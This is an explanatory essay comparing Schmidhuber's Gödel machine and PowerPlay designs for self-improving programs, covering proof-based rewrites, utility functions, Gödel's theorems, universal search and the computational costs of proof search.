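# PowerPlay and the Gödel machine: two designs for machines that improve themselves

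## What the two designs propose, and the ideas they rest on

The Gödel machine and PowerPlay are two designs for computer programs that improve themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, developed both at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland. Each design has a solver that works on tasks and a second part that looks for ways to change the system. Each also has an acceptance test, a rule that decides which proposed changes to keep.

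*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the earlier of the two designs, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code if it first proves mathematically that the rewrite is useful. A designer gives the machine its goal as a utility function, a formula that scores how well the machine's whole future goes. The solver, which can start out as any ordinary learning algorithm, works on the task while a proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that switching to it now has higher utility than keeping the current code and searching further. When the proof searcher finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may change the proof searcher itself. Schmidhuber wanted the machine to invent better learning algorithms and prove that they are better, a job that had always needed people.

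In *POWERPLAY* (December 2011), Schmidhuber sought a practical way to train a general problem solver from scratch, with no teacher and no set list of exercises. He modelled PowerPlay on the play of small children, who keep setting themselves little challenges and get bored with each one once they master it. A PowerPlay system invents its own tasks. It searches through pairs of a new task and a modified solver until it finds a pair in which the modified solver can do the new task and the old solver cannot. The modified solver must also still handle the whole repertoire, the stored list of tasks the system has already invented and learned to solve. The system then keeps the new solver, adds the task to the repertoire and searches again. Because the search favours pairs that are simple to describe and quick to check, the next task tends to be about the easiest thing the system cannot yet do.

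### Instrumental and final goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps reach another goal. For someone saving for a house, saving is an instrumental goal, and they would stop if they were given the house.

Self-improvement in a Gödel machine is instrumental in this way. The utility function is the final goal, and the machine makes a rewrite only if it serves that function. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a hard problem and a known lifetime of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of those years building itself a faster computer. In another, the most reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, so the machine may find it useful to become "dumb", as he puts it, by deleting most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

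PowerPlay has no outside goal of this sort. In its basic form, its only goal is to extend what the solver can do. Schmidhuber sees this growth in ability as a means. He hopes that skills learned in play will later help with tasks that people set, and he describes variants that include such tasks. But the basic algorithm does not check whether a new skill is useful for anything else.

### Reward and utility

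The usual way to give a learning program a goal is to send it a number, the reward, at every time step: positive when a robot reaches its target, say, and negative when it hits a wall. What matters is the total over time, and since the future is uncertain, the program has to work with an expected total. Schmidhuber writes the typical utility function of a Gödel machine like this (the notation here is slightly simplified):

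u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(t) is the reward at the current step t, and T is the last step of the machine's life. The machine's state, s, is everything in its memory, and Env is the state of the world around it. E_μ is an average over the ways the future might go, weighted by their probabilities μ. The designer doesn't have to give the machine μ exactly, only a set of possibilities that includes it.

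The machine's code is part of s, so the formula assigns a value to each version of the code. It also accounts for the time a rewrite takes. Suppose a machine earns 1 unit of reward per step and has 100 steps left. A rewrite would take 10 steps, during which the machine would earn nothing, and would then double its reward per step. Leaving the code alone would yield 100 units, and rewriting it would yield 90 × 2 = 180. With only 15 steps left, the same rewrite would yield 5 × 2 = 10 units, compared with 15 for leaving the code alone.

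Many problems can be put in this form. For a machine trying to settle Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), the reward can be 1/t, where t is the time it takes to produce and verify the proof. For a robot that must keep finding petrol to keep running, the reward can be proportional to its lifetime. A designer who cares more about avoiding disasters than about average performance can use the worst-case reward instead of the expected reward.

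### Code that contains its own description

A computer stores both programs and data as strings of bits in the same memory, so a program can read and overwrite its own code. Proving things about that code is harder, because the machine needs a full description of itself to reason from. This looks circular, since a description inside the program would have to include a description of itself, and so on.

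Schmidhuber answers that software can include a program that prints the software. An English instruction can reproduce itself in the same way: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Following it produces an exact copy of the whole instruction. The same words appear once as an instruction to carry out and once as text to copy, which avoids an infinite regress. A Gödel machine can likewise contain a complete description of its initial code, and its proof searcher can reason about itself.

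PowerPlay can rewrite less of itself than the Gödel machine can. The programs it tries out can read and alter the solver, but in the basic version they cannot change the outer loop that generates and checks them.

### Proof and its limits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes a formal system as a set of axioms, or starting statements, and rules of inference for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can check such a list mechanically. In a Gödel machine, the axioms cover the hardware, the initial program, the rewards, the utility function, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the ordinary mathematics of probability. The proof searcher uses these axioms to derive statements about how the machine would perform with different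 code.

Schmidhuber named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who published two theorems about such systems in 1931. Gödel encoded statements and proofs as whole numbers, so that a statement of arithmetic could refer to proofs, and even to itself. His theorems apply to consistent systems that contain a modest amount of arithmetic. A consistent system never proves both a statement and its negation. The first theorem is that every such system has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

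As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a statement that one system leaves open has a proof in another, if only because one can add the statement as an axiom. The first theorem therefore doesn't show that some truths lie beyond all proof, though people often read it that way. Consistency has practical importance for a machine that acts on its proofs. In an inconsistent system every statement has a proof, so a Gödel machine with contradictory axioms could prove any rewrite useful, even a disastrous one.

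Schmidhuber grants that the first theorem limits his machine, which must skip any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. He thinks nobody should worry about this, since without a proof "humans cannot do much either". That seems too quick, because whether a proof exists depends on the axioms, and human engineers can adopt new ones. They can also try a change and keep it if it works, which is how engineers improve most software. A Gödel machine can also change its axioms, but only after proving from the old ones that the change is useful.

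A related result, Rice's theorem of 1953, rules out any general procedure for deciding non-trivial questions about what an arbitrary program computes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) extends this to self-improving agents: no universal checker can certify improvements, although guarantees become possible again in a suitably bounded setting. Schmidhuber had responded to Rice's theorem in a similar way two decades earlier, arguing that it concerns functions with infinite domains, whereas a machine with a limited life encounters a limited number of events.

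PowerPlay uses Gödel's work mainly as an analogy. Adding a statement that a formal system cannot prove to its axioms produces a stronger system that keeps all the old theorems. Schmidhuber compares this to a solver that learns a task it could not do before and can still do all its old ones.

### Universal search

Both designs need a way to search an endless supply of candidate programs. Schmidhuber uses universal search, a method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973. It runs all candidate programs side by side, and each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. A 10-bit program gets about 1/2^10 of the time, or 1 part in 1,024. If that program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, the search finds the solution after about a million steps. If the shortest working program is 30 bits long and equally fast, the search takes about a trillion.

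The method is useful because nobody has to know in advance which program will work, but it multiplies the running time by 1,024 in the first case and by about a billion in the second. This factor depends on the length of the successful program and stays the same however large the problem gets. Theorists call the method optimal because they study how running time grows with the size of a problem, but the factor can make it far too slow to use in practice.

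Universal search also needs a quick way to recognise a solution, which partly explains the shape of both designs. Schmidhuber observes that if the task is to earn as much reward as possible over a lifetime, trying out a single way of behaving takes the whole lifetime. A proof about the behaviour is quick to check once found, so the Gödel machine searches among programs that write proofs. PowerPlay searches among programs that each produce a task, a modified solver and a demonstration that the pair passes. It can choose its own tasks, so it can favour those that take little time to check.

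### From the intelligence explosion to artificial curiosity

The idea of machines that improve machines is older than either design. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. In a passage reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, he reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good offered no method, and in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he wrote of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

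In a lecture published as Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber says that Gödel machines "in a certain sense" formalise Good's remarks. They formalise the loop in which a system improves the part of itself that makes the improvements, but not the intelligence explosion. Schmidhuber's main theorem compares the value of making each rewrite with that of waiting for another. It doesn't establish how often rewrites will occur or that there will be many.

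Another ancestor is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's 2000 model of the ideal agent with unlimited computation. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its environment works and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It drops the hypotheses that its observations contradict, then picks the action with the highest expected reward under the weighted average of the rest. No real computer can run it. AIXI also does not improve its own code, and with unlimited computation it would gain no speed by doing so. The Gödel machine is designed for limited time and memory, where efficiency matters. Hutter also devised a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length. Schmidhuber suggests that a Gödel machine could start with this version as its solver and replace it once it proves that something else is better.

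PowerPlay grew out of a different line of work, artificial curiosity, which Schmidhuber began in 1990. External rewards are rare in most realistic settings, so a learning program needs something to do between them. His first curious systems contained a neural network that predicted what the system would observe next. They earned reward in proportion to the network's errors, on the assumption that large errors meant there was something to learn. That assumption fails for a screen of random noise. Nobody can predict the noise, so the errors stay large and the system keeps watching. From 1991, he rewarded improvement in the predictions instead.

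His *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) restates this in terms of data compression. A program that has found a regularity in its observations can describe them more briefly, as the law of gravity does for falling apples. The curiosity reward is the number of bits saved. If a set of observations takes 1,000 bits to store, and only 700 after the program finds a pattern, the reward is 300. Once the pattern is familiar, it gives no further reward. Random noise gives none because it takes 1,000 bits before and after. A dark room gives almost none because its description was short to begin with.

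The same paper defends making curiosity a goal in itself. It concedes that a universal reward maximiser would discover the value of curiosity unaided wherever curiosity increased reward. But this could take an enormous amount of computation, so the paper argues that it is better to build the drive in from the start. This makes curiosity a final goal, even though the argument for it rests on its instrumental value. The paper explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

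Schmidhuber presents PowerPlay as a "greedy but feasible" version of this theory. In the full theory, an agent chooses its actions to learn as much as possible over its whole future, which is far too much to compute. PowerPlay instead takes whichever new task it can find and validate soonest. Schmidhuber acknowledges that it may therefore spend a long time on easy tasks and put off hard ones that would have been worth more. But a computer can run PowerPlay, and it cannot lose old skills, a guarantee his earlier curious systems lacked.

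The basic PowerPlay algorithm has no reward signal and no quantity to maximise, only a rule for what to keep. (A second variant adds a numerical trade-off between the resources needed to solve all tasks so far and a fixed bonus for each new one.) When Schmidhuber writes that the system is "motivated" to invent tasks, he is describing a loop that generates candidates until one passes, then starts again. The rule does not rank candidates that would pass, so the first one that the search finds and validates goes into the repertoire.

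## How a Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

A Gödel machine, like PowerPlay, carries out the first change that passes its acceptance test, but its test is much stricter because it requires a proof that covers the rest of the machine's life, including any rewrites it might make later. Schmidhuber describes the machine down to individual bits of memory in order to state exactly what it has to prove.

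### The parts of the machine

The machine's life runs in steps, from t = 1 to the last step, T. At each step the hardware carries out one elementary operation. The state s(t) is the string of bits in the machine's memory at step t. A fixed rule F, built into the hardware, determines each state from the previous state and the previous condition of the environment:

s(t) = F( s(t−1), Env(t−1) )

Schmidhuber names several stretches of this bit string. The variable *time* holds the current step number, *x* holds the latest input from the environment, and *y* holds the machine's output, such as a control signal for a robot. The software is *p*, and *p*(1) is the version the designer installs. The machine uses three more variables to rewrite itself. *Switchprog* holds the candidate rewrite, which is itself a program. *Proof* holds the proof under construction. *Switchbit* is a bit that starts at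 0, and setting it to 1 begins an unstoppable transfer of control to *switchprog*.

The initial software gives a fixed share of the steps to the solver, which turns inputs into outputs, and the rest to the proof searcher. Bas Steunebrink, then a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group, counts the scheduler that divides the time between them as a third part. He explains in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in California, that the searcher can look for improvements to all three parts, including the searcher itself.

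The programs that the proof searcher tests can read the machine's memory, but they can write only to proof, switchprog and a scratch area, and they can set switchbit only through a special instruction. Once switchprog runs, it can overwrite everything except the parts that only the hardware or the environment can set, such as time and x. The machine therefore has no permanently protected software, but p(1) stays in place until the searcher finds a suitable proof.

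The searcher tests what Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. Searching through all proofs in order of length would take time exponential in the length of the proof. But a short program with a loop can write a very long proof, so a search through programs may find that proof sooner.

Schmidhuber's searcher tests the techniques in phases, using a form of universal search. In phase i, a technique w gets 2^i × P(w) steps, where P(w) is a starting probability that can depend on the length of w. If each extra bit halves the probability, a 10-bit technique gets one step in phase 10, two in phase 11 and 1,024 in phase 20. After each test, the searcher clears the scratch area and tests the next technique. A technique can interrupt the search only by proving that the machine should rewrite itself.

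### The machine's description of itself

The trick that lets a sentence reproduce itself extends to any computation on a program's own code. *The Self-Improvement Problem* uses this result, a theorem named after the logician Stephen Kleene, in its proofs. For any procedure f that turns the text of one program into the text of another, the theorem guarantees that some program q behaves exactly as f(q) does.

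For a Gödel machine, let f be the procedure that takes a program's text and writes a proof searcher whose axioms describe that text. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program q that behaves exactly like f(q), the proof searcher whose axioms describe q. The program q can generate its own text whenever necessary.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point to the same structure in John von Neumann's work of the 1940s on machines that build copies of themselves. Such a machine carries a tape describing itself, which it follows to build the new machine and then copies into it. They argue that a system needs this kind of access to its own workings to modify itself completely, and that existing evidence doesn't show that large language models have it.

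Schmidhuber allows the description of the initial state to be incomplete. Many theorems about the machine's behaviour hold regardless of the values of some of its bits, and the machine can read parts of its memory as it runs.

### The axioms

The proof searcher starts from six kinds of axiom. The examples below state in words some formulas from Schmidhuber's 2003 report and a later journal version, *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009).

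| Kind of axiom | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each operation changes the state | If bit 65 is 0, the instruction pointer in bits 1 to 64 goes up by 1 |
| Reward | The value of inputs and the costs of actions and computation | Total reward goes up by 3 whenever bits 17 and 18 are both 1 |
| Environment | How the world may respond to the machine's outputs | The inputs follow an unknown probability distribution that a computer could calculate |
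| Uncertainty | Probability theory, arithmetic, calculus and the handling of bit strings | The standard laws of probability |
| Initial state | What the memory holds at step 1 | Bits 7 to 9 are 010 |
| Utility | The machine's goal | Maximise expected total reward over the rest of its life |

The instruction pointer is the part of memory that keeps track of which instruction comes next.

The environment axioms contain what the designer knows, or assumes, about the world. They can be very weak, as in the table. A stronger axiom is that the environment is a deterministic program, and that programs are less likely if they are hard to compute. Even stronger axioms are that each input reveals the full state of the environment, or that the designer can predict everything in advance. Stronger axioms make more theorems provable, but they are also more likely to be wrong about the machine's actual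 environment.

Another option is an axiom that specially marked inputs are true theorems from a teacher, so the machine can use them without proving them. Schmidhuber notes that this could greatly speed up the search but may be dangerous.

A Gödel machine can justify a rewrite without being certain about the future. One of Schmidhuber's sample theorems is that, if certain bits have certain values now, a particular input will arrive within 15,597 steps with a probability above 99.8%. The machine can combine such theorems into a proof that a rewrite raises its expected reward, even though the rewrite may turn out badly. Real hardware also makes errors, so Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine would treat its own operations as probabilistic, which would mean that no theorem was certain.

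### How the machine builds a proof

A proof technique has six special instructions besides ordinary arithmetic. Only these instructions can change `proof`, `switchprog` or `switchbit` while the initial software is running.

The instruction *get-axiom(n)* adds the nth axiom to the proof, and *apply-rule(k, m, n)* applies the kth rule of inference to theorems m and n and adds the result. Suppose axiom 4 is "bit 65 is 0 at step 1" and axiom 9 is "if bit 65 is 0 at step 1, the instruction pointer goes up by 1". A technique that calls get-axiom(4) and then get-axiom(9) has these as theorems 1 and 2. If rule 1 allows it to infer B from A and "if A then B", then apply-rule(1, 1, 2) adds a third theorem, "the instruction pointer goes up by 1".

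If a technique tries to use a rule where the rule doesn't apply, the searcher stops that technique. Invalid steps therefore never enter the proof, so the machine doesn't need to recheck the whole proof at the end.

*Delete-theorem(m)* removes a theorem to free memory. *Set-switchprog(m, n)* copies bits m to n of the scratch area into switchprog. This lets the same technique produce both a candidate rewrite and the proof that it is useful.

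The remaining two instructions connect the proof to the running machine. *State2theorem(m, n)* reads bits m to n of the memory and adds a theorem giving their values at a particular time. In Schmidhuber's example, a technique calls it at step 7,770,000 to read bits 6 to 9. The preliminary check and reading the clock take 5,555 steps, so the theorem is that these bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The machine therefore doesn't have to derive its memory's contents from the initial state, millions of steps earlier, and it can also use what it has since learned about the environment.

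But memory can change while the machine is reading it. The instruction pointer changes with every operation, including the operations that read it. *State2theorem* therefore first checks whether reading the bits might alter them, and does nothing if so. More generally, as Steunebrink explains in his interview with MIRI, automated reasoning methods commonly assume that the data do not change during the reasoning, which is false when the data include the reasoner's own changing state.

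Finally, *check()* tests whether the last theorem in the proof has the right form and whether enough time is left to act on it. If so, it sets switchbit to 1 and hands control to switchprog. No other instruction can do either of these things.

### The target theorem

The form that check() looks for is the target theorem. It concerns a particular step, t₁, and the program that switchprog holds at that step:

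u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁) ]

The sign ⊕ means "with this part replaced", so s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1) is the machine's state at step t₁ with switchbit set to 1. The two sides have the same environment and memory except for that bit. If the bit is 1, switchprog takes over, and if it is 0, the current software keeps running and its proof searcher keeps looking for other rewrites. The utility on the right therefore includes the reward from any rewrites that the current software would find and carry out later.

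The theorem refers to a step slightly in the future because checking takes time. Suppose that at step 5,000,000 a technique completes a proof about step 5,010,000. This gives check() 10,000 steps to recognise the theorem and set switchbit. If it finishes in time, it waits until step 5,010,000 has passed and then starts switchprog. Otherwise it exits and the machine stays as it was. After a missed deadline, the proof no longer justifies switching, because less of the machine's lifetime is left to make up for the time the switch takes.

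Schmidhuber sketches one way to prove the target theorem. The machine first proves a prediction about step t₁, for example that switchprog will contain 011010 and that p will still be the initial software. The prediction leaves out switchbit because the next proof compares both of its possible values. The machine then proves that, if the prediction holds, a switchbit of 1 gives higher utility than a switchbit of 0. The target theorem follows from these two results by a single rule of inference.

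In the 2009 version, Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, which replaces "greater than" with "at least as great as":

u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁) ] ≥ u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁) ]

Under this rule, the machine carries out any rewrite it can prove won't make things worse. For instance, it could use idle time to install a faster version of a routine without proving that it will ever need the routine again. The relaxed rule also permits pointless rewrites. If the machine can prove that it has no more reward to gain or lose, both sides are equal and the rule allows every rewrite.

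### An example with two speed-ups

For example, a machine might have a lifetime of 1 billion steps and perform the same task over and over. Each task takes 1,000 steps, including proof search, and earns 1 point. After 100 million steps, the searcher finds a rewrite that would cut each task to 500 steps. The rewrite itself would take 1 million steps, during which the machine would earn nothing. The 100,000 points it has already earned don't affect the decision, because the utility function counts only future reward.

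If the machine never changes, it will complete 900 million / 1,000 = 900,000 more tasks. If it makes the rewrite, it will have 899 million steps left for work and will complete 899 million / 500 = 1,798,000 tasks. Rewriting earns almost twice as many points, so it looks like an easy choice.

But the value of carrying on is 0.9 million only if the searcher would never find anything else. Suppose it would find another rewrite 100 million steps later, one that cuts the time per task to 250 steps, a fourfold speed-up on the original, and again takes 1 million steps. The machine now has three possible futures to compare.

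| What happens | Points in the next 100 million steps | Points in the last 800 million steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then make the fourfold speed-up | 100,000 | 3,196,000 | 3,296,000 |
| Switch now, and still make the fourfold speed-up | 198,000 | 3,196,000 | 3,394,000 |
| Switch now, and never find the fourfold speed-up | 198,000 | 1,600,000 | 1,798,000 |

Whether the machine should switch now or wait depends on how the rewrite affects its proof search. If the search continues as before, switching now gains 98,000 points. If the rewrite speeds up the solver by deleting the proof searcher, switching loses about 1.5 million points compared with waiting. If the switch only delays the fourfold speed-up, the gain shrinks by 2,000 points for every million steps of delay, so waiting is better when the delay exceeds 49 million steps.

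The proof must therefore cover what the searcher would do both with the rewrite and without it, so proving that tasks will take 500 steps instead of 1,000 is not enough. A machine that could foresee its searcher's discoveries would hardly need to search for them, but Schmidhuber points out that a Gödel machine only has to prove which choice has the higher utility, without calculating either utility.

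Sometimes the reward that any rewrite could bring has an upper limit. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts with a solver that needs a very long set-up phase, but it can earn the maximum reward in its environment by pressing a lever repeatedly. No later discovery could earn more, so there can be a short proof that the machine should interrupt the set-up and start pressing the lever.

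Other rewrites clearly help the proof search. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that makes one of the proof searcher's subroutines twice as fast and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to carry out. He thinks it may be easy to prove such a rewrite worthwhile, whatever the exact utilities are.

Even a rewrite that doesn't change the searcher can affect what the searcher finds, because proof techniques read the machine's memory. In the example above, the technique that would have found the fourfold speed-up might work only on the old solver's code. A proof in favour of switching would have to rule this out, or show that it is too unlikely to matter.

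In *Godel Machines*, a commentary he wrote as a doctoral student in Toronto, Michael Zhang says that assuming a searcher that can compute this expected utility "almost feels like cheating". He reasons that if a Gödel machine would solve the problem of general AI, building one must be at least as hard as that problem. Schmidhuber's point about ranking makes the searcher's job easier than Zhang suggests, but it helps most where there is a known limit on reward or a clear benefit to the search, and many useful rewrites would have neither. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post about how self-modifying systems could approve their successors, calls Schmidhuber's criterion "underspecified". The target theorem does leave a lot open, because it defines what the machine must prove about the value of further search but leaves how to prove it to the axioms and the searcher.

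### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is meant to show that a Gödel machine can take the first improvement it finds without getting stuck at a local optimum. A climber who only walks uphill gets stuck in this way when they reach the top of a small hill and can't get to the mountain behind it. According to the theorem, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes after proving a target theorem is "globally optimal" in the sense that starting the current switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one later.

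The proof takes only a few lines. At step t₁ the machine can either start switchprog or keep searching. The option to keep searching includes every other rewrite that the searcher might produce later, of which there may be infinitely many. If these made waiting at least as good as switching, the target theorem would be false. But the machine has proved the target theorem, so waiting must be worse. (This last step assumes that what the machine proves is true, which is more than consistency guarantees.)

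The argument is short because the hard part was choosing a target theorem that already contains the conclusion. The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of waiting, so a machine that has proved the inequality has proved that waiting is worse.

"Globally optimal" also has a much weaker meaning here than usual. It means only that making the rewrite is a better choice at that moment than waiting. In the example, a rewrite that halves the time per task can pass the test even though the machine will later find the fourfold speed-up.

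The result also depends on the searcher. If the searcher is poor, waiting is unlikely to gain much, so a mediocre rewrite can pass. If the searcher in the example would never find another rewrite, halving the time per task would be globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense, even if a human programmer could make the solver a thousand times faster. The result depends on the axioms too. If they describe the environment wrongly, the machine may prove that a rewrite is optimal when it isn't optimal in the real environment.

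The theorem does not cover good rewrites that the machine fails to prove useful, and some such failures are unavoidable. *The Self-Improvement Problem* constructs a problematic candidate for any acceptance test that always gives an answer. The candidate runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. A test that never accepts a bad candidate must reject this one, which is then a real improvement. Any completely reliable test therefore misses some improvements, and Schmidhuber chose reliability by requiring proof.

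### Why one theorem covers later rewrites

In the lecture published by Serious Science, Schmidhuber explains that the target theorem also accounts for changes made after the next rewrite, because the utility function adds up reward over the machine's whole remaining life. This matters because the next rewrite may replace the proof searcher with something quite different, which could then make destructive changes. Suppose a rewrite would double the machine's reward for a week but install an unreliable searcher that then wrecks the solver. The losses after that week would count against the rewrite, and the machine could not prove it useful unless the early gains outweighed them.

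For the same reason, the design needs no separate mechanism for improving how the machine improves itself, or for improving that mechanism in turn. Schmidhuber describes this as all the "meta-levels" collapsing into one. A better solver and a better proof searcher both have to pass the same test, which is whether they lead to more reward over the machine's life.

This makes some proofs very hard. If the new software will also act on proofs, the machine has to reason about what that software will prove and whether those proofs will be right. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) discusses how agents much like Gödel machines face the Löbian obstacle, which arises because a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true.

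### The rewrites Schmidhuber expected

Schmidhuber expected that small rewrites would often be easier to prove useful than total ones. One of the simplest would change only how the machine divides its time between the solver and the proof searcher. If there were good reason to expect few further discoveries, the machine could give more of its steps to the solver.

Other rewrites would change only the solver. The machine might prove that the solver should run experiments to learn more about its environment. Say that an experiment lowers the machine's score by 10 points and has a one in five chance of revealing a method that would add 100. The expected gain is 20 − 10 = 10 points, so the experiment is worth doing even though it will usually reveal nothing. This gives the machine a principled way to divide its time between trying new things and using what already works, a familiar problem in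 machine learning.

Schmidhuber thought that in many cases the machine would keep some kind of proof searcher. The machine might speed up certain subroutines, or change the probabilities P(w) so that promising techniques get more time. For instance, raising a technique's probability from 1/1,024 to 1/4 would give it 256 times as many steps in each phase.

The machine could also add theorems it has derived to its axioms. This would not increase what it can prove, but later proofs could use those theorems without deriving them again. In principle it could even change its utility function or build itself new hardware, if it first proved that doing so would be better according to its present utility function.

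To show why a limited rewrite may be the right one, Schmidhuber imagines an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. Part of its goal is to avoid going hungry. It has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, let alone a better plan for the rest of its life. But it may be able to prove quickly that it should leave now, and make a small rewrite that gets it moving and leaves the route for later. The proof searcher might well find a better plan by 9 pm, but the shops would be closed by then.

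## The cost of finding a proof, and attempts to build the machine

A Gödel machine has to find a proof while the change it justifies is still useful. The machine starts with a search method that Schmidhuber calls Bias-Optimal Proof Search. He proves a limit on how long the search takes, but the limit contains a constant that can be far too large for any real computer. Researchers who tried to build a Gödel machine also had to work out how to describe a running program precisely enough to prove anything about it.

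### What the search guarantees

The "bias" is the set of starting probabilities P(w) that the designer gives to each proof technique w. A search is bias-optimal if any technique that takes f steps finishes within f / P(w) steps of total search. For example, a technique that takes a million steps and has a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 would finish within a billion steps.

Schmidhuber's searcher, which gives technique w 2^i × P(w) steps in phase i, comes close to this. It skips any technique whose share would be less than one step. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most about 2^i steps altogether, twice as many as the phase before. Take a 20-bit technique with a probability of 1/2^20 that needs a million steps to write its proof:

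| Phase | Steps in the whole phase, at most | Steps for the 20-bit technique |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 1 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1,024 |
| 39 | 550 billion | 524,288 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1,048,576 |

In phase 39 the technique gets a little over half the steps it needs. The searcher stops it, clears the scratch area and starts it again from the beginning in phase 40, where it finishes. The 40 phases together take at most 2.2 trillion steps, or about 37 minutes on a computer that carries out a billion steps per second.

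Each additional bit halves the technique's probability and doubles the search time. At the same speed, the search could take 73 years to finish a 40-bit technique that needs a million steps, and 77 million years to finish a 60-bit one, which is shorter than eight characters of ordinary text.

Schmidhuber's theorem about the search is true in all these cases. If a technique can prove theorems of difficulty k in at most f(k) steps, then by this theorem the search needs O(f(k)) steps, or at most a constant times f(k). The constant is roughly 1/P(w) and doesn't depend on k. If the technique takes k² steps, doubling the difficulty makes the search about four times as long, whether the constant is a million or 10^18.

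The theorem also assumes that the technique works whenever it starts. In earlier uses of universal search, a program gave the same result every time. But a Gödel machine's techniques can read the machine's memory, including new inputs, so a technique that writes a useful proof in one phase might write a useless one in the next.

The number of bits a technique needs depends on the programming language. If the language has a single instruction for a common pattern of argument, a technique that uses the pattern may be hundreds of bits shorter. Schmidhuber leaves the language and the probabilities to the designer. He ends his paper by asking which generally useful theorems a designer should add to the axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them. A practical machine would depend heavily on such choices.

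If the first rewrite leaves the searcher in place, the searcher can also save time by reusing techniques that have already worked. Schmidhuber suggests using his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, an extension of universal search that stores each successful technique so that later ones can call it, or copy and edit it. The solver spends half of its search time on techniques that begin with the latest stored one, and the other half on techniques that start from scratch.

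Suppose the next proof needs the old 20-bit technique plus ten new bits, and again takes a million steps to write. Searching for this 30-bit technique from scratch could take more than 2,000 trillion steps. A searcher that starts from the stored technique has to find only the ten new bits, which takes about 4 billion steps. If the old technique doesn't help, the search still takes at most eight times as long as a bias-optimal search.

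### Searchers that cannot rewrite themselves

Two designs by Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, also rely on proof search, and Schmidhuber presents the Gödel machine as a way to avoid the computation they require. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a program that Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH. It starts with a formal description of a problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and runs three routines at once.

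One routine gets 10% of the time and works through all possible proofs in order of length. It looks for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers as the slow one, within a stated time limit. A second routine, also with 10% of the time, calculates these limits for the current input. The last routine gets the remaining 80% and runs whichever program currently has the lowest limit. It runs the program for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching to a program with a lower limit if one has been found.

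Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n tables of numbers. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a method from 1969 takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.81. When Hutter wrote, nobody knew whether any method could do it in a number proportional to n² log n. If a provably correct method that fast existed, HSEARCH would take at most about five times as long as that method on large enough tables, even if nobody ever discovered it.

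The full limit on HSEARCH's running time is:

time ≤ 5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c

Here t(x) is the proven time limit of any program on the input x, and d and c are constants that depend on that program but not on x. Hutter gives c as 40 × 2^(L+1) times a multiple of L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, c is more than 10^300 steps. A computer running at a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^27 steps.

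Hutter is open about this. He concedes that the constants seem to spoil any direct use of the program, and he warns that the O() notation "can be severely misleading". (Schmidhuber describes the factor of 5 as only slightly above 1, but Hutter's paper reports that he could not get it below 4. Next to c, the difference hardly matters.)

Hutter's other design is AIXI(t,l), the version of AIXI with limits on time and program length. Before its first action, it checks every possible proof up to a certain length to find programs that provably never overestimate the reward they will earn. The programs can be at most l bits long and take at most t steps per action. Before every action, AIXI(t,l) runs all of these programs and follows the one that predicts the most reward for itself. If l is just 100 bits, that could mean running about 10^30 programs per action.

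In both of these designs, the proof searcher is fixed, so it never gets faster. Schmidhuber puts the slowdown at typically far more than 10^1000. A Gödel machine can replace its searcher, and because its utility function counts every step, switching to a faster one can be worthwhile. It also needs to prove only what affects its reward, whereas HSEARCH looks for programs that are correct on every possible input, even if only one input matters.

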